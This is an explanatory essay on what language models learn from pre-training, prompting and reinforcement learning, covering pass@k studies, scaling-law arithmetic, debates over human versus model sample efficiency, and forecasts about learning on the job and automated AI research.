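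The models learned mainly from worked examples, as the exercise view would suggest, and less from explanations of grammar, although a student would expect a chapter on verb endings to help. They may also have found a similar sentence and replaced a few words, which is closer to using a phrasebook than to learning a language. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed, so the models did not simply ignore it. Newer models, which reason at length before they answer, may also be better at applying a stated rule.

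### Python for a model from 1930

Kalamang was new to the models, but translation wasn't, and their training data included hundreds of other languages. A model trained only on text from before a cut-off year can be given an activity that its training data never mentions. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after a certain date does not reliably remove its later knowledge, so researchers train models from scratch on the older text.

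As of April 2026, the largest language model trained only on older text was Talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested models trained on this older text on problems in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. The prompt included other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at a problem. The older-text models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, which includes code, but they slowly improved as training was scaled up.

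Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the code and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Books from before 1931 describe both ciphers and subtraction, so Talkie needed only to connect a familiar idea with an unfamiliar notation. The result might also have been luck, since a model that copies examples with random small changes will sometimes make the right change in 100 attempts.

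Talkie is a weak model in general, so its poor results don't show that models can't learn a truly new activity from a prompt. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy on easy science questions at 55.8%, compared with 50.8% for the largest GPT-2 and 77.4% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. Poor scans partly explain this weakness. In tests by Levine and colleagues, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from machine-read text of the period as from text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

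The filters also missed some later text, from which Talkie learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. This would spoil a test of historical foresight but probably matters little for Python.

A harder test of the same kind is to explain why the physics known before 1900 can't account for observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, is given this task. But its developer also trained it on such contradictions with reinforcement learning, which changed its parameters, so its answers don't show what the original model could have learned from the prompt alone.

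## What reinforcement learning adds after pre-training

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, making its successful attempts at problems more probable. If pre-training has already produced a capable learner, a small amount of this training should make a large difference.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems. After 150 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 128 problems, its accuracy on a different set of 500 problems had risen from 34.5% to 74.4%. In that time it wrote about 150,000 solutions and saw no worked examples. But the base model may already have been able to solve most of these problems, though not reliably, which would also explain so quick a gain.

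### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that is right 2% of the time fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13, so its pass@100 is 0.87. The model looks hopeless when judged on single attempts, but reinforcement learning could greatly raise its accuracy just by making its rare correct answers reliable.

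Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of them contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

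Reinforcement learning can raise a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lower its chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. Pass@k is the average, over all problems in a test, of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and after training it has a 90% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen from 87% to 50%.

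The formula also shows when practice can start. A model with a 2% success rate that tries a problem eight times solves it at least once 15% of the time. Once its success rate reaches 10%, it does so 57% of the time, and learning speeds up. At a rate of one in 10,000, all eight attempts nearly always fail, and the model learns nothing from the usual methods.

### The coverage principle

Practice therefore depends on the base model giving good answers at least a little probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study why next-token prediction tends to produce models that do. They compare how probable an answer y to a question x is in the training text with how probable it is for the model, and count it as missed if the model is at least N times less likely to give it:

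Cov_N = P[ p_text(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N ], with y drawn from the text.

Despite the name, a lower value is better. If an answer makes up 10% of the answers in the text and the model gives it 0.05% of the time, the ratio is 200, so the model misses that answer at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

The logarithm in the loss favours good coverage. When a token appears that the model gave almost no probability, the loss is very high, and training strongly corrects the model.

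Still, the loss is an imperfect guide to coverage. If D is the model's loss on a whole answer minus the lowest possible loss, then Cov_N is at most D / log(N/e). With D = 2 and N = 1,000, the model misses at most 34% of answers. But D tends to grow with the length of the answer, and at D = 20 the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can be much better than this bound implies for long answers. When they trained networks to find routes through graphs, the share of missed answers did not grow with length, but it sometimes rose during training even while D was still falling.

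They also prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For reinforcement learning, they write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their theory also assumes that the training text contains good answers to the task reasonably often, which is plausible for textbook problems but not for problems that nobody has solved.

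### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and the interpretation of pictures. The further-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows the percentage of 821 similar problems, none used in training, that Qwen2.5-7B solved at different points in a longer run on the same 2,000 problems.

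| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The decline is small at first. Yue and colleagues tried five other reinforcement learning methods, and three of them left pass@256 slightly above the base model's. The base model, given many attempts, solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition. A version trained by another team solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

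Lucky guesses might inflate these counts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, the researchers removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any working, then read the successful solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had solved seven, and for five of them at least one solution was sound (a sixth was unclear). The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. These numbers are small, and the solutions are hard to check. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct sets up the right equation but makes two errors that cancel: it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The results on programming problems are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely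 to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models caught up on those problems too.

Yue and colleagues also measured, for two problems, how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they were among its most likely solutions. By contrast, fine-tuning a base model on long solutions written by a stronger model raised its score at every number of attempts. Such fine-tuning, called distillation, uses the same next-token loss as pre-training. In these experiments, next-token prediction extended what the model could solve, while reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable.

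That is close to what the exercise view predicts about later training, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a base model has background knowledge but still has to learn to solve problems. A defender of the reading view could answer that the base model's training data included many worked solutions, and that the model's rare successes might depend heavily on them.

### Choosing a different word

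Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a solution reinforcement learning makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from training.

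All these solutions began with "Alright", as the trained model's usually do. Forcing only that first word raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%. The later borrowed tokens contributed more, and inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce their benefit. Each borrowed token also affects everything the base model writes after it. Solutions averaged 6,217 tokens with the borrowed tokens, compared with 3,248 when the base model worked alone.

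The base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it seldom made certain decisions on its own. Whether learning to make those decisions counts as a new skill depends partly on how "new skill" is defined. A chess player who knows how every piece moves and then learns when to attack has surely learned something.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of short training to better formatting of answers. A small model got 29 school word problems wrong before this training and right afterwards, but even before training it could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking, so longer training did improve the reasoning somewhat.

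### Beyond the base model's reach

Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and used several measures to keep the model's attempts varied. It reported that the trained model found solutions the base model could not, especially on puzzles that the base model did badly at.

In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of them at Nvidia, tested ProRL's models on about 3,400 questions, usually with thousands of attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. In one puzzle, linked points must be coloured so that no two neighbours have the same colour. On a hard version, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On a task about counting legs, the ProRL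 model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

The starting model in this comparison had already learned, through distillation, to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The comparison therefore measures what reinforcement learning added to pre-training and distillation together, not to pre-training alone.

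*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If a model solves a problem in roughly one attempt in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Most of ordinary training goes into problems like this. The extra practice can't raise pass@256 on them, but it can still make the model favour its preferred approach more strongly, and the model may then lose rarer solutions to other problems.

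The researchers therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The model could learn from failures alone because their method makes failed attempts less probable, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model had solved.

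A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it, since a model with a 0.2% success rate would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a wider gap between results before and after training, for a model that had to find its way through mazes shown as images. On mazes with two turns, the model failed even with 512 attempts before training and solved about 10% of them afterward.

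*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two camps by suggesting that practice first narrows a model's range, then widens it if training continues long enough. The runs described here do not consistently follow that pattern. Yue and colleagues saw the range narrow steadily over 450 steps. Wu and colleagues found that on two tests the range widened midway but ended narrower than it started.

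### Controlling what the model has already practised

In these studies, researchers usually don't know exactly what was in the base model's training text, so they can't tell which skills pre-training had already covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the text themselves. Their program links a set of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and turns them into a word problem about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.

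They trained networks with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. In the tests, they counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which excludes most lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, practice raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, it could also raise pass@128, by up to 42%. This worked best when the network practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it solved occasionally. It had nothing new to learn from problems that were too easy, and it solved too few of the hardest ones to have much success to reinforce. On this account, Yue and colleagues tested models on familiar kinds of problem, where little was left to gain, while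 the studies that found new abilities used tasks that pre-training had barely covered.

A second experiment varied how much of a network's pre-training data came from a rare setting. The data included problems with up to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in the rare one. The network was then trained with reinforcement learning on problems of every difficulty in both settings. When the rare setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, reinforcement learning did not transfer the network's skills to it. At 1%, the network learned to solve even problems with 20 operations there.

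The network needed only simple examples of the new setting and learned the rest through practice, which is good evidence that pre-training can prepare a model to learn. But without those examples, knowing how to do the same calculations in other settings was not enough, which counts against any version of the exercise view on which only structure matters. The experiment also can't show whether ordinary web text would have prepared the network equally well, because it was pre-trained only on worked arithmetic problems.

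Zhang, Neubig and Yue also divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training. Mid-training here meant more next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, combining the two did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone.

### Why two similar models gained differently

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a number game called Countdown. For example, a player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similarly low level, but after 250 training steps Qwen was right about 60% of the time and Llama about 30%.

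The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Before any practice, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. As Qwen improved, it checked results and changed course more often, while Llama rarely did either.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, they first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. It did equally well when the example solutions all showed the habits but were wrong. Fine-tuning on solutions of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left its score at 30% to 35%, so room to write more was not enough.

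This priming was specific to Countdown, so the researchers also tried changing Llama's general training text. They continued its pre-training on mathematical web pages selected to contain more of the four habits, and Llama again improved as much as Qwen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue mention a similar explanation for why Qwen models generally gain more from reinforcement learning than Llama models, which is that Qwen's developers used more suitable text in mid-training.

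The result with wrong solutions is hard to explain on the reading view. A student who absorbed the content of those solutions would have learned mistakes, but Llama benefited from the way they proceeded. But Llama's original pre-training, despite trillions of tokens, had clearly not made it a good learner for this game. How well a base model learns from practice depends on what its training text let it rehearse.

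### A proof that nobody had written

Most test problems, or problems similar to them, have solutions somewhere on the web, but the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, had none. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to solve the problem, but had improved a long-standing result on a related question.

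On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps are valid. According to a letter by Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge set the direction by combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and finding the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then went further, making suggestions that astonished Alpöge. The Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes Alpöge as presenting the complete argument before having mastered much of the mathematics around it.

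This rules out the claim that a language model can only return what people have already written. Another objection, made in 2025, was that a base model asked for the solution to an unsolved problem would at best reply that nobody knows. That may still be true of a base model, but the objection is out of date because developers now train models further with reinforcement learning.

The proof does not show which stage of training supplied the ability. Pre-training presumably gave Claude much of the number theory, and perhaps the capacity to combine distant parts of it. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to sustain a very long argument and to notice when an approach was failing. Alpöge's guidance also mattered, and a proof checker may have helped. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. The model will complete the whole proof about once in 1,024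 attempts. If a checker tests each step and the model can try each one up to ten times, it will complete the proof 99% of the time, with no change to its parameters. To find out what the later training contributed, Anthropic would have to give the base model the same guidance, the same checker and as many attempts.

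## Why models need far more text than people do

A model such as Claude trains on far more text than any person could read. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens while growing up, at some 2,000 words an hour, and that a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much text as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much. A person would need about 900,000 years to get through 10 trillion tokens at the same pace.

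Next-token prediction is an extremely inefficient way to read. People often remember a fact after seeing it once or twice, whereas networks trained on invented biographies needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach their full capacity for storing facts. Some of the extra text goes toward breadth, since a leading model knows something about almost every subject. But even if its training text were divided among a thousand specialists in different subjects, each share would still be 50 to 1,000 times as much as a specialist reads in a lifetime.

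### Evolution as an earlier round of training

Amodei finds the difference puzzling, though probably not important. In February 2026 he told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that language models start as blank slates, with random weights, whereas a human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. Pre-training has to make up for whatever evolution built into the brain. Amodei places both pre-training and reinforcement learning somewhere between human evolution and learning over a lifetime. He places learning from the prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If this is right, we shouldn't expect the token counts to match, because the person's count leaves out what evolution contributed.

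Karpathy had made a similar comparison in October 2025, when he described pre-training to Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* as "crappy evolution". A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, so its DNA must somehow encode a skill that a network would have to learn. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution on a computer, but developers can get a usable starting point by training a network to imitate internet documents.

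Patel objects that DNA has too little room for a trained brain. The human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Even 3 gigabytes is an overestimate, because the genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, and at 2 bits per letter they take up only 0.75 gigabytes. Patel estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections between cells, or about 17,000 for every bit of DNA. Patel thinks evolution produced something more like the settings and loss functions that engineers choose before training, and that each person's brain then does the equivalent of training during life. Karpathy largely agreed when Patel raised this, and said that DNA must encode learning algorithms that take over after birth.

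The genome is too small to hold a detailed copy of a trained brain, but it could still provide a large head start. The experiments with cellular automata showed that a short program can produce a great deal of structure, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find a good one. But the best artificial head starts so far have cut the text a model needs by only about a third, which is tiny compared with the 50,000-fold gap between models and people.

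In November 2025 Sutskever, by then running SSI, gave Patel another reason to doubt that evolution explains the whole difference (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). People may have inherited much of their ability to see, hear and move, because their ancestors depended on those skills for millions of years. But their distant ancestors didn't do algebra or write code. If people also learn those subjects quickly and reliably, Sutskever argued, they probably have a better way of learning in general. One could reply that mathematics builds on older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and places, so evolution may have helped with it indirectly.

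Sutskever suggested that evolution could encode a sense of how well things are going in very little space. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before its solution gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. But a chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. Researchers call an estimate of how well things are going a value function, and Sutskever suspects that emotions shape the human one. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning faster, though he thinks a model could eventually learn the same things without one.

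### The cost of each further skill

Evolution also can't explain why models need so much data after pre-training. Someone who already programs doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Yet AI companies pay experts to demonstrate and grade tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files, and Patel estimates that teaching each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A model may also attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

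This is a problem for the exercise view too. If pre-training mainly builds a learner, the model should need little data to learn new skills afterwards. The reinforcement learning results are mixed. Qwen2.5-7B improved greatly after practising on only 2,000 problems, but it made dozens of attempts at each, and it could already solve many such problems some of the time.

Amodei answers that companies collect all these tasks to get a model that can handle tasks it has never seen, not to teach it each one. He says they once collected varied web pages for the same reason. If he is right, each additional skill should require less data as the range of tasks grows. Patel's evidence is that companies still buy enormous amounts of expert data. This shows that they find the data worth paying for, but not how well a model would do without it.

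### What unlimited parameters would save

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps models need so much text because they are smaller than brains. Patel guesses that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the number of connections in a brain. To find out how much text a larger model could save, we can use the formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to their experiments in 2022, in a paper named after its model, Chinchilla:

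L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other letters are constants, with a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

The computation needed for training grows with N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget who makes a model 1% larger has to train it on 1% less text. The larger size lowers the parameter term by 0.34% of its value, and the missing text raises the data term by 0.28% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel out, so

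a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ,

and the parameter term is b/a = 0.82 times the data term.

Suppose the data term is 0.17 and the parameter term 0.14. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can rise to 0.31 without changing the loss. The model can therefore manage with less text, by a factor of

(0.31 / 0.17)^(1/0.28) = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size can't explain the gap. Ten trillion tokens would shrink to about 1.2 trillion, which is still nearly 6,000 times what a person takes in.

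However, the calculation assumes the best split between size and text, but companies prefer a smaller model trained on more text because it costs less to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models may train on up to 100 times the text that the Chinchilla formula recommends for their size. At that extreme, the parameter term is about three times the data term, and unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 140. Ten trillion tokens would shrink to about 70 billion, which is still roughly 350 times what a person takes in. So size may explain a good deal more of the gap than Patel allows, but not all of it. Both results also apply the formula far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

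Holding the loss constant is also an odd way to compare models with people, because people are bad at predicting tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues roughly estimated that people do worse at it than the smallest version of GPT-2. GPT-2 trained mostly on about 9 billion tokens, according to Patel and Han, which is only 45 times a person's 200 million. The gap is much larger if the model must match people at things GPT-2 can't do, such as following a long argument.

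### A video game without its usual cues

A critic writing in 2026 argued that most of the gap disappears once the comparison includes what people have already learned. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have used vastly more data. The critic compares the driving lessons to fine-tuning and the teenager's earlier life to pre-training, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move, how people behave and what a road is.

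The critic's main evidence is a 2018 study by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who changed the appearance of a simple video game without changing its rules. In the original, a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and uses a key to open a door. People who have never seen the game know immediately what most of these things are for. The researchers replaced the objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made things with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side. Many of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, the time people needed rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising the moves.

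Most of these changes had little effect on a learning program playing a smaller version of the game, because it had not learned beforehand what a ladder was. Much of people's speed at a new game therefore comes from what they learned before. That fits the exercise view's claim that most of the work goes into building the learner. But the missing cues made people about ten times slower, not thousands of times, possibly because people still knew a lot about space and cause and effect.

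Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain might learn, agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with everything that a driving company's software has learned from. But he argues that no existing general learning program could drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If one could, he says, somebody would surely have used it, since that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. If he is right, people learn better than these programs even from the same data.

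The critic replied that such a program might be too big for a car's computer, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. But the critic conceded that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to keep learning from new experience.

### Sights, sounds and imagined practice

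A child also takes in far more than words. The critic estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so by this count the eyes send 2.4 million billion bits in that time, about 15 times the information in a model's training text of 40 trillion tokens.

Patel's own estimate of what a person's senses take in by adulthood is thousands of times lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The two figures differ largely because nobody knows how to discount the repetition in what people see, such as a living room that looks much the same from one second to the next.

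Blind and deaf people provide a better test than either estimate. Patel points out that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although deaf people who rely on signing and reading probably take in fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind, and adds that vision probably accounts for more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain. If all that visual data explained how well people learn, blind people should learn much less well.

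People may learn some things by practising in their heads. A program can do something similar by learning a model of its surroundings, then trying out actions in that model. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that works this way, beat the human average over a set of 26 Atari games after only two hours of play on each. Its results were very uneven. It scored below the human on 11 of the games, and in Private Eye, which requires long exploration for few rewards, it scored 100 points against about 70,000. The critic takes the successes as evidence that methods already in use elsewhere could close much of the remaining gap, though they would use more computation for each piece of real experience.

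Byrnes argues that we should count the imagined practice too. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, trained on 40 million games. Even if only 100 of those had needed a real board, he says, we would still want to know about the 40 million. A person who replays a game in their head also isn't paying attention to anything else, so the replay replaces new experience.

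Byrnes and the critic disagree more about how to fix current models' shortcomings than about what those shortcomings are. Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm, efficient enough to train a human-level system on roughly one gaming graphics card. The critic expects known techniques to be enough, but only with a great deal of computation.

### Two students

In the same November 2025 conversation, Sutskever and Patel discussed why a model can excel on a test but fail at ordinary work. Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best in the world. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but with even more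 practice, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

Patel asked what the student with 100 hours had done before that practice, and suggested that pre-training might be another 10,000 hours of practice that developers get without having to arrange it. Sutskever answered that this student has "it", a talent he remembered in a fellow undergraduate. He sees no exact human equivalent of pre-training. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

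The comparison is awkward for the stronger exercise view because both students practise, but only the one who practised less seems to have become good at learning. If Sutskever is right, a vast supply of exercises can produce many separate skills without producing a learner as good as a person. The word "it" names the difference but doesn't explain it. Sutskever told Patel that he has ideas about the underlying principle but wouldn't discuss them publicly. He also acknowledged that human brain cells may do more computation than researchers think, which would make it harder for models to learn as well as people do.

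### Better text or better models

If researchers had been closing the gap, newer designs should get much more out of the same text. Patel and Han tested this on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model, with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. They then trained models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

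At the largest budget tested, 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent. If developers divided the saving from better recipes about evenly between smaller models and less text, six years of improvement would have roughly halved the text a model needs, which is slow progress towards closing a 50,000-fold gap.

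Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has made it possible to train very large models without the run breaking down or becoming impractically slow. This may be the recipes' biggest contribution, but the experiment leaves it out because a model trained with 10¹⁹ operations is too small to show it. Small models also have little spare capacity, so careful selection of text probably helps them more than it would help a leading model.

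The result also doesn't favour either view of pre-training. Most of the improvement in the training text came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. For instance, some developers train a program to predict which pages will improve a model's performance. A page may help because it states more facts or because it gives the model better practice.

### Learning on the job

New employees often take months to become useful, as they learn how an organisation works and what their manager likes. A model's parameters, by contrast, normally stay the same however long a customer uses it. According to the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast monologue *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the leading AI companies are betting that this won't matter much. They expect practice on millions of tasks with checkable results to produce a general problem-solver, and prompts to become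 long enough to hold months of experience. Inefficient training would then be a one-off cost, spread over billions of conversations.

Amodei defends a version of this bet. He describes learning from the prompt as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term form of learning on the job, and points out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code in its prompt. He also thinks there is a good chance that models will be able to keep learning on the job within a year or two, perhaps just through longer prompts, but he thinks most of the economic benefit could come without this.

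At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about 2 million words. A model like the larger Llama 3, which stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its prompt, would need about 640 gigabytes to hold them all. That much memory is expensive for one customer but possible, and newer designs need less. However, an employee also learns from what they see and from what happens when they try something, which the word count doesn't include.

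Patel doubts that storing everything is the right approach. People compress what they experience, which Patel thinks helps them find general lessons. Whatever a model works out in a prompt is also lost when the prompt ends, unless someone finds a way to put it into the parameters. Patel estimates that between 30% and 50% of a company's computation goes into serving customers, and almost none of that work now improves the model. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who does endless case studies but may never take an internship.

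Many jobs are also impossible to rehearse. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in identical copies of the software, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because the company would block them. Patel suspects this is one reason models have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites. Winning an election or building a business is even harder to rehearse, because the result may take years and nobody can rerun events to see which decision mattered. A model could only learn such work from a small amount of real experience, so how efficiently it learns would matter a great deal.

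If Amodei is right, models should get steadily better at jobs they never trained for as their training becomes more varied and their prompts longer. On Patel's view, they should improve fastest at work they can repeat and check, and remain poor at other jobs until they can learn from doing them. Sutskever, whose view is closer to Patel's, told him that a superintelligence might resemble a very able and eager 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. The critic of the sample-efficiency gap predicts that models could take over many jobs even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people, because a company only has to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it likes.

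### Why Patel's forecast changed

In June 2025 Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that if AI progress stopped, existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. For example, a model could tidy up transcripts, but it couldn't learn Patel's preferences over time, so Patel still hired a person to do it. Some people expected AI to remove this limitation by automating AI research. Patel once called this "super implausible", because the automated researcher would lack learning abilities that children have.

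In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November), Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The main reason for the change was progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better, since much of it involves trying many ideas and measuring which ones work.

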